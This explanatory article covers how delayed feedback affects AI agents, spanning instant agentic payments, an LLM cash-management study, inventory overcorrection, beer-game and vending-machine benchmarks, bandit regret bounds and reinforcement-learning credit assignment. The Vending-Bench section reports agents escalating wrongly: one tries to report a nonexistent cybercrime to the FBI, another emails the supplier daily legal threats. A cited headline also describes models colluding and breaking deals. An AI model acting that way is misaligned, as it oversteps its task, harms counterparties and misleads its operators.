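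Suppose an agent makes 20 purchases a day at $50 each, and one seller in fifty never delivers. If the buyer discovers this after 14 days, the agent has by then made 280 purchases worth $14,000, and about $280 of that has gone to sellers who never deliver. The figures are the same whether the payments settle in three days or one second. With cards, the buyer can still dispute the $280, because even a 60-day limit on disputes leaves more than six weeks to file. With x402, the buyer gets the money back only if those sellers choose to refund it.

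Faster settlement makes payments safer for an agent that sells, but often riskier for one that buys. A company that ships goods against an ACH debit may learn two banking days later that the buyer's account was closed. With an instant payment, it knows it has been paid before it ships, and nobody can take the money back. Coinbase acknowledges that this irreversibility protects sellers and leaves buyers with the burden of choosing whom to pay.

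Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) argue in *Agentic Settlement Protocol* that instant, final payment suits data, tools and the use of AI models, where each payment is small and the seller delivers at once. They think it works badly for purchases such as a flight or a plumber's visit, which cost more, which buyers often cancel, and for which the seller should not receive the money until the work is done. Their company would operate the alternative they propose, so they have an interest in finding x402 inadequate for such purchases. But the distinction seems sound, because a buyer can judge a data file within seconds but must wait until after the visit to judge a plumber's work.

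Small payments still add up when an agent makes them quickly. An agent that pays one cent every second spends $864 a day, and the buyer has no right to recover any of it. Coinbase's software lets a buyer cap the size of each payment and the total over a period, and restrict which sellers the agent can pay. Buyers need these limits partly because Coinbase's catalogue of services lists endpoints that have received a payment, but Coinbase doesn't vouch for what they return.

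The outcome of even a one-second payment is briefly unknown. If the network is slow, the facilitator may report that it has submitted the payment but has no confirmation yet. An agent that reads this as a failure and signs a new payment can pay twice. Coinbase tells developers to check the first transaction before requesting another. Its spending controls reserve the money before each payment and hold it while the outcome is unclear. This may stop the agent before it has spent its full limit, but it prevents an unconfirmed payment from taking the agent over that limit.

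### Does finality suit agents?

Citi's *Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes instant payments as "uniquely positioned" for shopping by AI agents because they offer speed, finality and detailed data for matching payments to orders. The arguments for speed and data are convincing. An agent that has to pay one supplier before it can order from the next would waste days waiting for ACH, and good payment data makes errors easier to find afterwards. Finality is less clearly an advantage for the person whose money the agent is spending.

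Davidovic and Tourpe also see the main risk in irreversibility. They think it is dangerous to let adaptive systems make irreversible payments without proper controls, checks or accountability, but they do not consider using AI to make payment decisions dangerous in itself. A language model can respond differently to the same request, whereas a payment system has to apply its rules the same way every time. They propose dividing the work into three layers.

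In the first layer, the only one that uses the AI's judgement, the agent interprets what the user wants, compares offers and proposes a payment. The second checks the proposal against fixed rules, including a *mandate*, digitally signed by the user, that sets out what the agent may buy and how much it may spend. If the proposal fails, the software rejects it or sends it back to the agent. The third layer settles approved payments exactly as instructed, and the settlement is final.

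This arrangement is compatible with Citi's view, because finality in the third layer does little harm if the second layer stops bad payments. But the rules cover only what someone thought to write down. If a company allows its agent $200 for printer paper, the second layer will block a $2,000 order but pass a $150 order for paper of the wrong size. The mandate limits the loss from each mistake but doesn't improve the agent's choices.

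Lawyers and payment specialists raised a similar problem at a meeting in June 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026). They expected lawsuits over agents that run up large costs while legitimately pursuing a user's goal. Proof of a valid mandate wouldn't settle such a case, because authorisation would not be in question. The participants also doubted that agents would stay within their mandates, and discussed a buyer who sets a limit of £200 and whose agent finds the product for £202. A fixed rule in the second layer would block that purchase if neither the agent nor the merchant could override it.

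Neither Citi nor the IMF note gives figures on losses. Citi is promoting a type of payment that banks sell, and the IMF note sets out a conceptual framework for a market it describes as still at an early stage. Use of the x402 protocol is also uncertain evidence of demand. Participants at the roundtable heard that it had reportedly handled over 150 million transactions but that volumes had since fallen considerably, which suggests that incentives may have inflated the early numbers. OpenAI has withdrawn its instant checkout pilot.

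When a payment is final within a second, any check has to happen before it is made. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend human approval for large or risky payments and a way to interrupt an agent before it makes more payments. They also warn that waiting for a person can leave other parties short of money they were expecting. Some systems instead delay finality. UK banks can hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours, and an authorise-and-capture escrow keeps the buyer's money until the seller delivers.

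Instant payment also requires money to be ready at the moment of payment. *AgentBank* (2026) points out that each agent's wallet must hold enough to cover that agent's busiest moment. If ten agents each sometimes need $100, but never more than $300 in total at once, separate wallets tie up $1,000, while a shared reserve of $300 would be enough. *AgentBank* proposes such a reserve. Separate wallets have one safety advantage, which is that an agent cannot spend more than its wallet holds. With a shared reserve, the operator would need to set a spending limit for each agent.

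### A language model as a bank's cash manager

Banks face the same problem with far larger sums. In a real-time gross settlement system, such as Fedwire in the US or Lynx in Canada, banks pay each other one payment at a time, and each payment is final immediately. To make these payments, they need *liquidity*, meaning money available at the central bank, which they get by pledging assets. Holding too much is expensive, but holding too little delays payments. A bank's cash manager decides how much liquidity to get in the morning and how quickly to send payments during the day. Managers often wait for money from other banks to arrive before sending their own.

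In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025), who work at the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of Canada, tested whether a language model could make such decisions. They gave OpenAI's o3 model short written scenarios without specially training it, and ran each one ten times in separate sessions.

In the first scenario, the bank had a $10 balance and two $1 payments waiting, and an urgent $10 payment might arise in the next period. The model held back both small payments in all ten runs. It did the same when the amounts were in thousands, millions or billions, or when words such as "important" replaced "urgent". When the chance of the urgent payment varied, the model still held back both payments in all ten runs at every probability from 50% down to 0.5%, in nine runs at 0.25%, and in seven at 0.1%.

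Aldasoro and Desai interpret this as a consistent precautionary motive. It may also show that the model paid too little attention to the odds. Holding back $2 is worthwhile only if that costs less than the risk of delaying the urgent $10. If each dollar of the urgent payment costs k times as much to delay as an ordinary dollar, and p is the probability that the payment arises, the condition is

p × 10 × k > 2

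Caution is clearly right at 50%, because k only has to exceed 0.4. At 0.1%, caution is right only if delaying an urgent dollar costs more than 200 times as much, and the prompt gave no costs to support such a ratio.

The second scenario added uncertainty about incoming money. The bank again had $10, with payments of $1 and $2 waiting. It had a 90% chance of receiving $2 in the same period and a 50% chance of facing an urgent $10 payment in the next. The model sent the $1 payment and held the $2 payment in nine of ten runs, and held both in the other.

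The paper acknowledges that the model's usual choice, sending $1, was not fully optimal. If the bank sends $1 and the incoming $2 payment arrives, it has $11. If it sends $2 instead, it has $10, which still covers the urgent payment. If the incoming payment doesn't arrive, the bank has $9 or $8, and neither is enough. Sending $1 was therefore no safer than sending $2, and it cleared less of the queue.

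In the third scenario, the model had to choose how much liquidity to obtain at the start of the day, at a cost of 1.5%. A $5 payment was waiting, and an urgent $10 payment had a 90% chance of arising in the second period. The bank had a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each of the first two periods. Delaying payments had a cost, and borrowing at the end would cost more than the initial liquidity. The model chose $5 in eight of ten runs and more in the other two.

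That choice was sound, but the explanation contained a serious error. The model put the chance of having to borrow at 0.00045, or 0.045%. With $5, the bank can cover the urgent payment only if both incoming payments arrive, so the chance of a shortfall is

0.9 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8%, forty times the model's figure. The mistake did no harm because another $5 of liquidity would have cost 7.5 cents, while the shortfall had an expected cost of only about half a cent (if borrowing costs 3%). With less reliable incoming payments or higher penalties, an error of that size could lead to the wrong decision. A manager who checked only the answer would miss it.

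In another test, a later OpenAI system filled in an online questionnaire by itself. Some questions described unusual instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent between $1 million and $5 million. The agent completed the form and tended to ask for human review in suspicious cases. This is encouraging, but the test left out the staff time and payment delays that false alarms cause in a bank.

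These results show that a general-purpose model could produce reasonable advice in 2025, and newer models would probably make fewer arithmetic errors. But the results are weak evidence of how an agent would perform over a working day. Each main scenario ended with a single decision, so the model got no feedback on whether the urgent payment came and never had to recover from a bad choice. The study did not compare the model with human cash managers on the same tasks, and it moved no real money. In 2025 Aldasoro and Desai wrote that the agent "closely replicates" good practice, but in the journal version they more cautiously describe its recommendations as "broadly consistent with" it.

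The experiments also involved only one bank, but in a real system one bank's outgoing payments are another's incoming ones. If many banks used a model that held back payments because of a one-in-a-thousand chance, each could be waiting for money that the others were keeping. Payments could then stall even though every bank had acted prudently. In a later summary, Aldasoro and Desai recommend simulating many banks' agents together before any system-wide use, and starting with low-risk work such as non-urgent payments, with people still in charge.

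## What goes wrong when an agent acts before earlier results arrive?

An agent that repeats an action because it can't yet see the effect may cause the effect twice, as with the unconfirmed payment. The damage is greater when the agent is steering a quantity, such as a stock level, towards a target, because it later has to undo each unnecessary correction, and the effect of undoing it is also delayed.

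### Overcorrection

Suppose a warehouse is 100 units short of its target, and its regular deliveries match its sales. An agent watches the stock continuously and places extra orders at a rate of 20% of the shortage per hour. Orders take 10 hours to arrive. During those 10 hours the shortage stays at 100, so the agent orders 20 units an hour, or 200 in total, which is twice what it needs. The shortage is gone by hour 15, but the extra orders keep arriving, and at hour 25 the warehouse has 150 units too many. If the agent returns surplus stock by the same rule and with the same delay, it overshoots again and is about 208 units short at hour 44. Each later swing is nearly 40% larger than the one before.

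If x is the error, k the rate of correction and d the delay, the error changes according to

x′(t) = −k · x(t − d)

The error shrinks to zero only if kd is below π/2 (about 1.57), and it does so without overshooting the target only if kd is at most 1/e (about 0.37). In the warehouse, kd is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the swings grow.

The limit of π/2 comes from assuming an error that oscillates at constant size, x = cos ωt. Its rate of change is a quarter of a cycle out of step with the error, so the delayed correction can match that rate only if the delay is exactly a quarter of a cycle (ωd = π/2) and the sizes are equal (ω = k). Together these conditions give kd = π/2. The other limit comes from assuming a smooth decline, x = e^(−st). The equation then requires k = s·e^(−sd), and the right-hand side is never larger than 1/(ed), so a smooth decline is possible only if kd ≤ 1/e.

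With a 10-hour delay, the agent must therefore correct less than 15.7% of the error per hour to settle at all, and less than 3.7% to avoid overshooting. However, with slower correction, a real shortage takes much longer to fill.

The agent can avoid this trade-off if it subtracts its outstanding orders from the shortage before it orders more. It then orders 100 units in total and never overshoots, however fast it works. Even partial counting helps. If the agent counts a share β of the stock on order, its order rate u follows

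u′(t) = −kβ · u(t) − k(1 − β) · u(t − d)

The term without a delay damps the swings. When β is at least one half, this term has at least as much weight as the delayed term, so the loop settles whatever the delay. At β = 34%, it settles as long as kd stays below about 3.7. The agent can only get this damping if it knows what each outstanding action will do. An order for 20 units normally brings 20 units, but the effect of a price cut is much harder to predict.

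### The beer game

People tend to forget about orders that haven't arrived yet. The best-known evidence is the beer distribution game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they decide how much beer to order from the next player up the chain, and they pay for both unsold stock and unfilled orders. Orders and deliveries each take time, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

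*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) summarises a classic experiment, published by Sterman in 1989, in which small changes in customer demand became large swings in orders by the time they reached the factory. Researchers call this amplification the bullwhip effect. Sterman's players closed an average of 26% of a stock gap each week but counted only 34% of the beer already on order.

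With a delay of about four weeks, kd for such a player is only about 1, so one player's orders would settle down if that player acted alone. In a chain, however, each player's fluctuating orders become the next player's demand. When Joo and colleagues simulated a chain that follows Sterman's estimates, the retailer's orders had 0.75 times the variance of customer demand, but the factory's had 3.76 times. With a rule that counted all the stock on order, the ratio stayed between 1.06 and 1.19 throughout the chain, and total costs were less than half as high.

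In 2006, Croson and Donohue tested whether other causes could explain the swings. They told every player the distribution of customer demand, kept prices constant and removed any need to order in batches or ration stock, but the swings remained. They also let players see one another's inventories, which reduced but did not eliminate the bullwhip effect, according to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025). So people who are given better information don't necessarily use it when they order.

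### Language models in the beer game

Language model agents can also fail to count everything on order. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) had agents with shallower and deeper reasoning play the game, and Joo and colleagues cite it as evidence of this mistake.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced all four players with language models and compared their costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. Older models had roughly double the students' costs. Without any special help, GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and the small model Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% lower.

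But results varied widely between identical games. GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 over 30 games but reached 8,644 in the worst one. In Qwen-3 4B's games, the retailer's orders hardly differed from run to run, but the differences grew closer to the factory and as the weeks passed. Taking a majority vote over 10 or even 100 answers did not steady the orders, as it should have if random variation in the model's answers were the only cause. Long and colleagues attribute the variation to how the models make decisions, including overreacting to backlogs and neglecting stock on order.

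In the same study, showing a model how much stock was on order helped little and often made the swings worse. A fixed budget for each player worked better because it blocked panic orders. It cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, but by only 3% for Qwen-3 4B, which already performed well. Further training on the costs of the whole supply chain produced the largest gains.

Joo and colleagues tested newer models in a version of the game with an import port that a typhoon might close. In normal weather, all four models kept their orders steadier than customer demand at every stage, so the usual bullwhip effect was absent. Their costs were 4% to 77% above those of the rule that counts all stock on order, but below those of the rule based on Sterman's players. Differences were larger after a typhoon warning.

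| Who placed the orders | Share of stock on order counted | Extra cost caused by the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Sterman's human players | 34% | Not tested |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69% to 90% | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47% to 80% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% to 84% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27% at most | 169 |

The extra costs for Terra and Sol are small enough to be due to chance. Sonnet's extra cost is about 16% of its chain's cost in normal weather. At two of the four stages, Sonnet's agents ordered more when more stock was already on the way.

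Timing mattered as well as quantity. The warning came on day 11, an order took four days, and the port was due to close on day 17, so the importer had only days 11 and 12 to place orders that would arrive before the closure. Sonnet's chain placed 27% of its extra orders on those two days, while the other chains placed 38% to 51%. During the closure, Sonnet's importer ordered about two more units a day, although nothing could arrive until the port reopened. When a fixed rule placed extra orders of the same size, they cost only 23 to 37, so overordering alone doesn't explain the loss.

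The agents also could not cancel orders, so they had no reversal window. When the typhoon turned away, they had already bought most of the extra stock. Over the next 12 days they carried 1.3 to 3.8 times the surplus of a chain that had prepared for the expected shortage.

The link between ignoring stock on order and losing money could be a coincidence, since only four models were tested. The models also ran at a low reasoning setting, on ten sequences of customer demand. Joo and colleagues suggest testing the link directly by stating each agent's stock, including what is on order, in the prompt. Long and colleagues' earlier results give some reason to doubt that this would be enough.

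### When a late delivery looks like a failure

An agent that sees no effect may also conclude that the action failed. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a language model agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, paying a fee of $2 a day. The agent orders stock by e-mail, and the supplier delivers it a few days later. A second agent, standing in for a human worker, then fills the machine.

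In the usual failure, a supplier e-mailed the agent to confirm an order and give an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent told its worker to stock the machine. Sometimes the delivery had not arrived yet and came later that day, so the worker reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but many agents treated the error as a crisis.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, then tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI when the $2 fee kept appearing. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, and then e-mailed the supplier legal threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent recovered after it noticed that the arrival e-mail was dated later than its attempt to restock.

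These failures don't show in the models' average results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but it sold nothing in its worst run. A full memory was not the main cause of the failures, since the day an agent's memory filled up was only weakly correlated (0.17) with the day its sales stopped.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a newer version of the test that runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and deliveries that are late or fail. This is harder for the agent because some missing deliveries will never come. It then needs a rule for how long to wait, such as checking again the next day and contacting the supplier after three days.

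Scores have risen steadily. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports final totals of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, but its machines competed with each other, so the figure is not directly comparable. Current models clearly run the business for longer without breaking down. But a final balance also reflects prices and negotiation, so it doesn't show how well the models handle delay.

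In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent runs 20 machines for 180 days, and stock takes about three days to reach a shared warehouse. A fixed rule used for comparison, which subtracts outstanding orders before buying more, finished with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with 309,000, but Claude Sonnet 5.5, Kimi K3 and two other recent models finished with between 92,000 and 148,000. The rule also adjusts prices and product choice, so its lead over those four models does not come from counting orders alone.

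Kimi K3 still sometimes acts before earlier results arrive, but it can also wait for them. On day 170 of one run, it tried to restock seven sites while an order was still in transit, and the simulator rejected all 49 requests because those products were not in the warehouse. The agent then ended the day and waited for the delivery, which the 2025 agents had failed to do. In another run, Kimi K3 repeated an identical order for 21 products six times. One of those products had sold nothing in the period, and the warehouse already held 2,158 units of it.

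Sonnet 5.5's mistakes also varied with the setting. Its agents held too much stock in the typhoon test, but in AutoVend its machines were empty on a quarter of machine-days, often while the right products were in the warehouse.

When revenue arrives late, an agent can also run out of money before it learns whether its purchases were good. *MerchantBench* (2026) simulates a year of running an online shop, in which the agent needs cash immediately but gets feedback on each order later. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which also simulates a year of online retail, two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt as early as day 17, before any revenue had settled. Those agents could not have learned anything from their sales, so only a limit on early spending would have protected them.

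### Choosing between options while results are outstanding

The warehouse agent knew what an order would do, but agents often have to learn which option works best while earlier results are still on their way. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 e-mails, one at a time, and picks one of ten subject lines for each. An unopened e-mail counts as a loss of 1 and an opened one as 0, and each result arrives 100 e-mails later.

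*Regret* measures how much the agent loses by not knowing the best option from the start:

regret = total loss of the agent's choices − total loss of the best single option

If the best subject line would have left 7,000 e-mails unopened and the agent's choices left 7,300, the agent's regret is 300. Some regret is unavoidable, because the agent has to try poor subject lines to discover that they are poor. Researchers therefore look for upper bounds, which guarantee that an algorithm's expected regret won't grow faster than a certain rate.

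Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the effect of delay depends on how the results are generated. In the *stochastic* case, each subject line has a fixed chance of success, so a result that arrives 100 e-mails late is as informative as an immediate one. The delay does harm only through the poor choices the agent makes while waiting, so it increases regret by an amount on the order of the largest number of outstanding results.

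In the *adversarial* case, the results can follow any pattern, including the worst one for the algorithm. This can happen without a real opponent, since readers' tastes may shift or a spam filter may start to block a phrase. A late result can then be out of date. Joulani and colleagues proved a bound for this case in which delay multiplies the regret instead of adding to it.

Their method runs several copies of a learning algorithm designed for immediate results. A copy that has made a choice is busy until its result arrives. The method uses a free copy for the next e-mail, or creates a new one if all are busy. With a constant delay of 100, it needs 101 copies, one for each outstanding result and one to make the next choice. Each copy sees the result of its last choice before it chooses again, so it runs as if there were no delay.

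The bound follows in two steps. If an ordinary algorithm's regret over n choices is at most f(n), the regret of all M copies is at most the sum of their separate bounds. Each copy handles only part of the e-mails, and because f grows more and more slowly, the sum is largest when they share the work equally. Total regret over T choices is therefore at most

M · f(T/M)

When there are K options, the best f(n) is of order √(Kn), so the total is of order √(MKT). The method is wasteful because the copies don't share what they learn. Each of the 101 copies sees about 99 e-mails, or ten per subject line, and has to find the best subject line from those alone.

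Joulani and colleagues didn't know whether a better bound was possible. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (György and Joulani, 2020) explains that later researchers found one, in which the delay and the number of options are not multiplied together. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives the best adversarial bound as order √(TK) + √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. Here D is 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000.

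| Case | Order of the bound | With T = 10,000, K = 10, delay d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | √(TK) | 316 |
| Stochastic results | √(TK) + d | 416 |
| Adversarial results, separate copies | √((d + 1)TK) | 3,178 |
| Adversarial results, later bound | √(TK) + √D | 1,316 |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful for comparing relative size but not for predicting the number of lost readers. Halving the delay to 50 would lower the stochastic figure by 50 and the later adversarial figure by 293, so faster feedback helps more when conditions may change. At a delay of 10, √D equals √(TK), so the delay adds as much to that adversarial bound as exploring ten options does.

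György and Joulani reach nearly the same bound with a single learner that uses whatever results have arrived. The learner favours options with low estimated losses, and its step size controls how strongly it reacts to those estimates. The step size should be smaller when more results are outstanding. In the e-mail example, a delay of 100 reduces the best step size to about a third of its value without delay. The warehouse agent had to slow down for a similar reason.

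Their learner can also ignore results that take too long. Suppose 100 of the e-mails, all in the first half, take 5,000 rounds to produce a result and the rest take ten. The total delay is then 599,000, with a square root of about 774. If the learner skips the 100 slow results, it loses at most 1 on each, and the delay term falls to 100 + √99,000, or about 415. But this assumes that no single loss is larger than 1. If the slow results include a lawsuit, the agent would be ignoring the ones that matter most.

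An operator may not know in advance whether results will be stochastic or adversarial. Schlisselberg and colleagues designed an algorithm that starts by assuming each option's results follow fixed probabilities. It uses the weaker options less and less but keeps trying them occasionally. If the weaker options later improve more than chance would explain, it switches to an adversarial method. The algorithm matches the best possible bound in both cases, apart from logarithmic factors.

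These guarantees assume that a choice doesn't change later losses. That is reasonable for e-mails to different people, but not for the warehouse, where each order changes the stock the agent sees the next day, so an algorithm with a good regret bound can still produce the swings of the beer game there.

### One total for many actions

All these methods also require matching each result to the choice that produced it, but an invoice, for example, often gives only a total. Schlisselberg and colleagues mention a 2018 model by Pike-Burke and colleagues in which the agent sees only the sum of the results that arrive in the same round. Running separate copies fails here because there is no way to tell which part of the sum belongs to which copy.

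An agent can still learn averages if it varies what it does. Suppose it makes 100 paid calls a day to two suppliers, and the invoice shows one daily total. If it always splits the calls equally and pays $150, it knows only that the two prices add up to $3. If it makes 60 calls to supplier A and 40 to B and pays $140, then switches to 20 and 80 and pays $180, it can work out that A charges $1 and B charges $2. With ten suppliers it would need at least ten different mixes, and more if the prices vary from call to call.

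Delay makes these comparisons less accurate, because some of Monday's calls may appear on Wednesday's invoice. To reduce this error, the agent can use one supplier for several days in a row and discard the invoices from just after each switch. If charges can arrive up to two days late, a ten-day block leaves eight usable days, while a three-day block leaves one. Longer blocks give clearer results but keep the agent on the worse supplier for longer. If B costs $100 a day more than A, a ten-day trial of B costs an extra $1,000. If A cuts its prices while the agent is testing B, the comparison will be wrong.

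The total doesn't show which calls were unusually expensive. If one of the 100 calls costs $50 instead of $1, the agent can see that the bill is $49 too high but not which call to avoid next time. The same total could come from 49 calls that each cost a dollar too much, which would need a different remedy. Separate accounts for each agent would narrow the search to one agent's calls. The operator can trace the charge to a single call only if the supplier records an identifier with the call and prints it on the invoice.

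## How can an agent learn from a reward that comes long after the action?

In many tasks, each action changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next one, which was not true of the calls on a shared invoice. The agent gets a single result at the end. *Reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that deals with such sequences. An agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earned more.

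Suppose an agent handles a customer's complaint in ten steps, such as reading the order history, asking a question and offering a replacement. A month later the customer either renews a subscription, for a reward of 1, or cancels, for a reward of 0. The *state* is the situation at a given step, including the messages so far and the stock in the warehouse. An *action* is what the agent does in that state, and an *episode* is one complaint from start to finish. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, which here is 0 or 1. The *value* of a state is the average return from that state onwards if the agent keeps behaving as it does now. If 70% of customers renew after reaching a state, its value is 0.7.

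An agent that knew these values could learn without waiting. If offering a replacement leads from a state worth 0.5 to one worth 0.7, the agent can tell a month before the renewal that the offer was a good move. But the values are hard to learn because all the evidence comes at the end.

Many methods also *discount* later rewards, multiplying them by a factor such as 0.99 for each step of delay. A reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its weight, but one 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%, so discounting can leave a late reward with almost no effect on learning. The calculations below omit discounting.

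### Passing estimates back or averaging outcomes

*Monte Carlo* learning waits for the episode to end and then moves the estimate V for each visited state s towards the actual return G:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(G − V(s))

The learning rate α is the share of the gap that each update closes. *Temporal difference* (TD) learning doesn't wait for the end. After each step it uses the reward r from that step and the current estimate for the next state, s′, in place of the rest of the episode:

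V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + V(s′) − V(s))

Suppose an agent always visits ten states in the same order and always receives a reward of 1 after the last. Every state then has a true value of 1. All estimates start at 0, and α is 0.1. With Monte Carlo learning, the first state's estimate is 0.1 after one episode and 0.19 after two, and it first exceeds 0.5 after seven.

TD learning is much slower here. In the first episode only the tenth state's estimate changes, because every other state is followed by one whose estimate is still 0. In the second episode the ninth state's estimate rises to 0.01, a tenth of the tenth state's 0.1. The first state's estimate doesn't change until the tenth episode, when it rises by only 0.1¹⁰. It is about 0.025 after 50 episodes and reaches one half after 97. In effect, each episode moves the value back by a tenth of a step, so ten steps take about 100 episodes and twenty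 take about 200.

Monte Carlo learning does so well in this chain because the outcome is certain. Suppose instead that one first action yields $1 more than another on average, while later events vary the final result by a standard deviation of $10. The agent would need about 800 episodes with each action for the $1 difference to be twice its standard error. A TD update is less noisy than a Monte Carlo return because it includes the randomness of only one step, rather than every later step, and V(s′) already averages over earlier episodes. But TD estimates are biased for as long as V(s′) is wrong.

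### When the cost becomes exponential

In the chain, the number of episodes needed grows roughly in proportion to the delay. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) instead concludes that TD learning needs a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay. Its theorem assumes that all estimates start at zero and that the only reward comes at the end. It proves that a state's first update shrinks exponentially with its distance from the reward, and the one ten-billionth in the chain is an example. A tiny first update doesn't by itself make learning exponentially slow, because later updates are larger.

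The exponential claim applies to agents whose path varies from one episode to the next, because the environment is random or the agent is exploring. For these agents, value moves back a step only when the agent returns to a state it has visited before, and the number of possible paths may double with every step. For an agent that always takes the same path with a constant learning rate, Arjona-Medina and colleagues cite an earlier result that learning time is "superquadratic", growing faster than the square of the delay. The results from the chain roughly match this if one counts single updates instead of episodes. Ten states need 970 updates and twenty need 3,940, about four times as many.

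They also cite a proof that learning is exponentially slow if the learning rate is 1/i at a state's i-th update. With this rate, each estimate is the plain average of all its update targets, including the zeros from before any information about the reward reached that state. In the ten-step chain, the first state's estimate then takes about 8,700 episodes to reach one half, and each extra step multiplies that number by about 2.7.

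*Eligibility traces* shorten the process. Each state gets a trace of 1 when the agent visits it, and the trace is multiplied by λ, a number between 0 and 1, at every later step. The agent uses each new error in its estimates to update all the states' estimates at once, in proportion to their traces. With λ = 0.9, the first state's trace is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, by the time the reward arrives. The first episode therefore raises that state's estimate to 0.039, and the estimate reaches one half after 15 episodes.

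| Episodes until the first state holds half its true value | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, rate 0.1 | 7 | 7 |
| TD with traces (λ = 0.9), rate 0.1 | 15 | 25 |
| One-step TD, rate 0.1 | 97 | 197 |
| One-step TD, rate 1/i | about 8,700 | about 190 million |

Setting λ to 0 gives one-step TD, and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo learning, which is noisier. At 0.9, the eligibility trace fades to about 0.00003 of its initial value after 100 steps, so an agent with much longer episodes needs a higher λ, which makes learning noisier.

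### RUDDER and the change in the forecast

RUDDER was an attempt to remove the delay by moving the reward. A neural network learns to predict the final return from the whole sequence of states and actions so far. The method then pays each step the change in that prediction:

r̃ₜ = Ĝ(first t steps) − Ĝ(first t − 1 steps)

Here Ĝ is the predicted return, which counts as 0 before the first step. Suppose an agent handles a short complaint in five steps and the customer later renews. After each step, the network predicts returns of 0.50, 0.50, 0.80, 0.75 and 1.00. The steps receive rewards of 0.50, 0, 0.30, −0.05 and 0.25, which add up to the actual return of 1. The first reward mostly reflects the agent's starting situation. The agent receives 0.30 as soon as it offers a replacement at the third step, and loses 0.05 for a curt message at the fourth.

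If the last prediction had been 0.95, RUDDER would have added the missing 0.05 at the end. The redistributed rewards always add up to the real return, so the best policy stays the same even when the predictions are poor. When the predictions are perfect, the expected sum of future redistributed rewards is zero at every step. The agent can then judge an action just by averaging the redistributed rewards it received right after taking it.

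However, the network learns only from completed episodes, so in the complaint example it cannot make useful predictions until the first customers have decided whether to renew. RUDDER reduces the number of episodes an agent needs, but the agent still has to wait a month for each result.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three small tasks designed to expose the weaknesses of earlier methods. In one, the agent has to walk towards a bomb and try to defuse it, but each step towards it brings a small penalty and the large reward comes only at the end. On all three tasks, RUDDER learned significantly faster than every method they compared it with, and its advantage grew with the delay.

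The evidence from 52 Atari video games is weaker. With RUDDER, a standard algorithm learned faster on 32 games and slower on 20, and finished with higher scores on 29 and lower scores on 23. If the two methods were equally good, a split in final scores at least this uneven would occur by chance about half the time. RUDDER considerably improved scores on four games that the researchers had picked out for their long delays. They acknowledge that the network takes extra time to train, handles very long sequences poorly and can produce false rewards.

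Later researchers still divided the return among steps, but often without forecasting it. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes several of these methods. One learns a reward for each step directly, requiring only that the rewards add up to the return. Another gives every step an equal share, and a third fits the return using random samples of steps. Lin and colleagues' own method cuts an episode in two at an arbitrary point and learns a reward for each part. Like RUDDER, it then uses differences to score steps, measuring how much the first part's reward changes when a step is included.

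A recent comparison suggests that a statistical test can sometimes find the decisive step faster than a forecast. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, used a watch-repair task in which one decision at the start determines the return 50 steps later. RUDDER needed an average of 3,327 episodes to learn the task, while Selvakumar's method needed 1,532 and identified the true causal structure in all 20 trials. The method counts how often each part of the state changes after each action, then uses a statistical test to find which parts the agent controls. This works when the state consists of a few numbers that the agent can see in full, which is rarely true of an agent that reads web pages and e-mails.

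### One score for sixty decisions

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents. The model attempts a task, software checks whether it succeeded, and training makes the choices in successful runs more likely. *Credit assignment* means working out which choices in a run caused its result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the problem published between January 2024 and July 2026. In one cited set-up for fixing software bugs, a run averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, where a turn is one model response together with the result of the tool it called.

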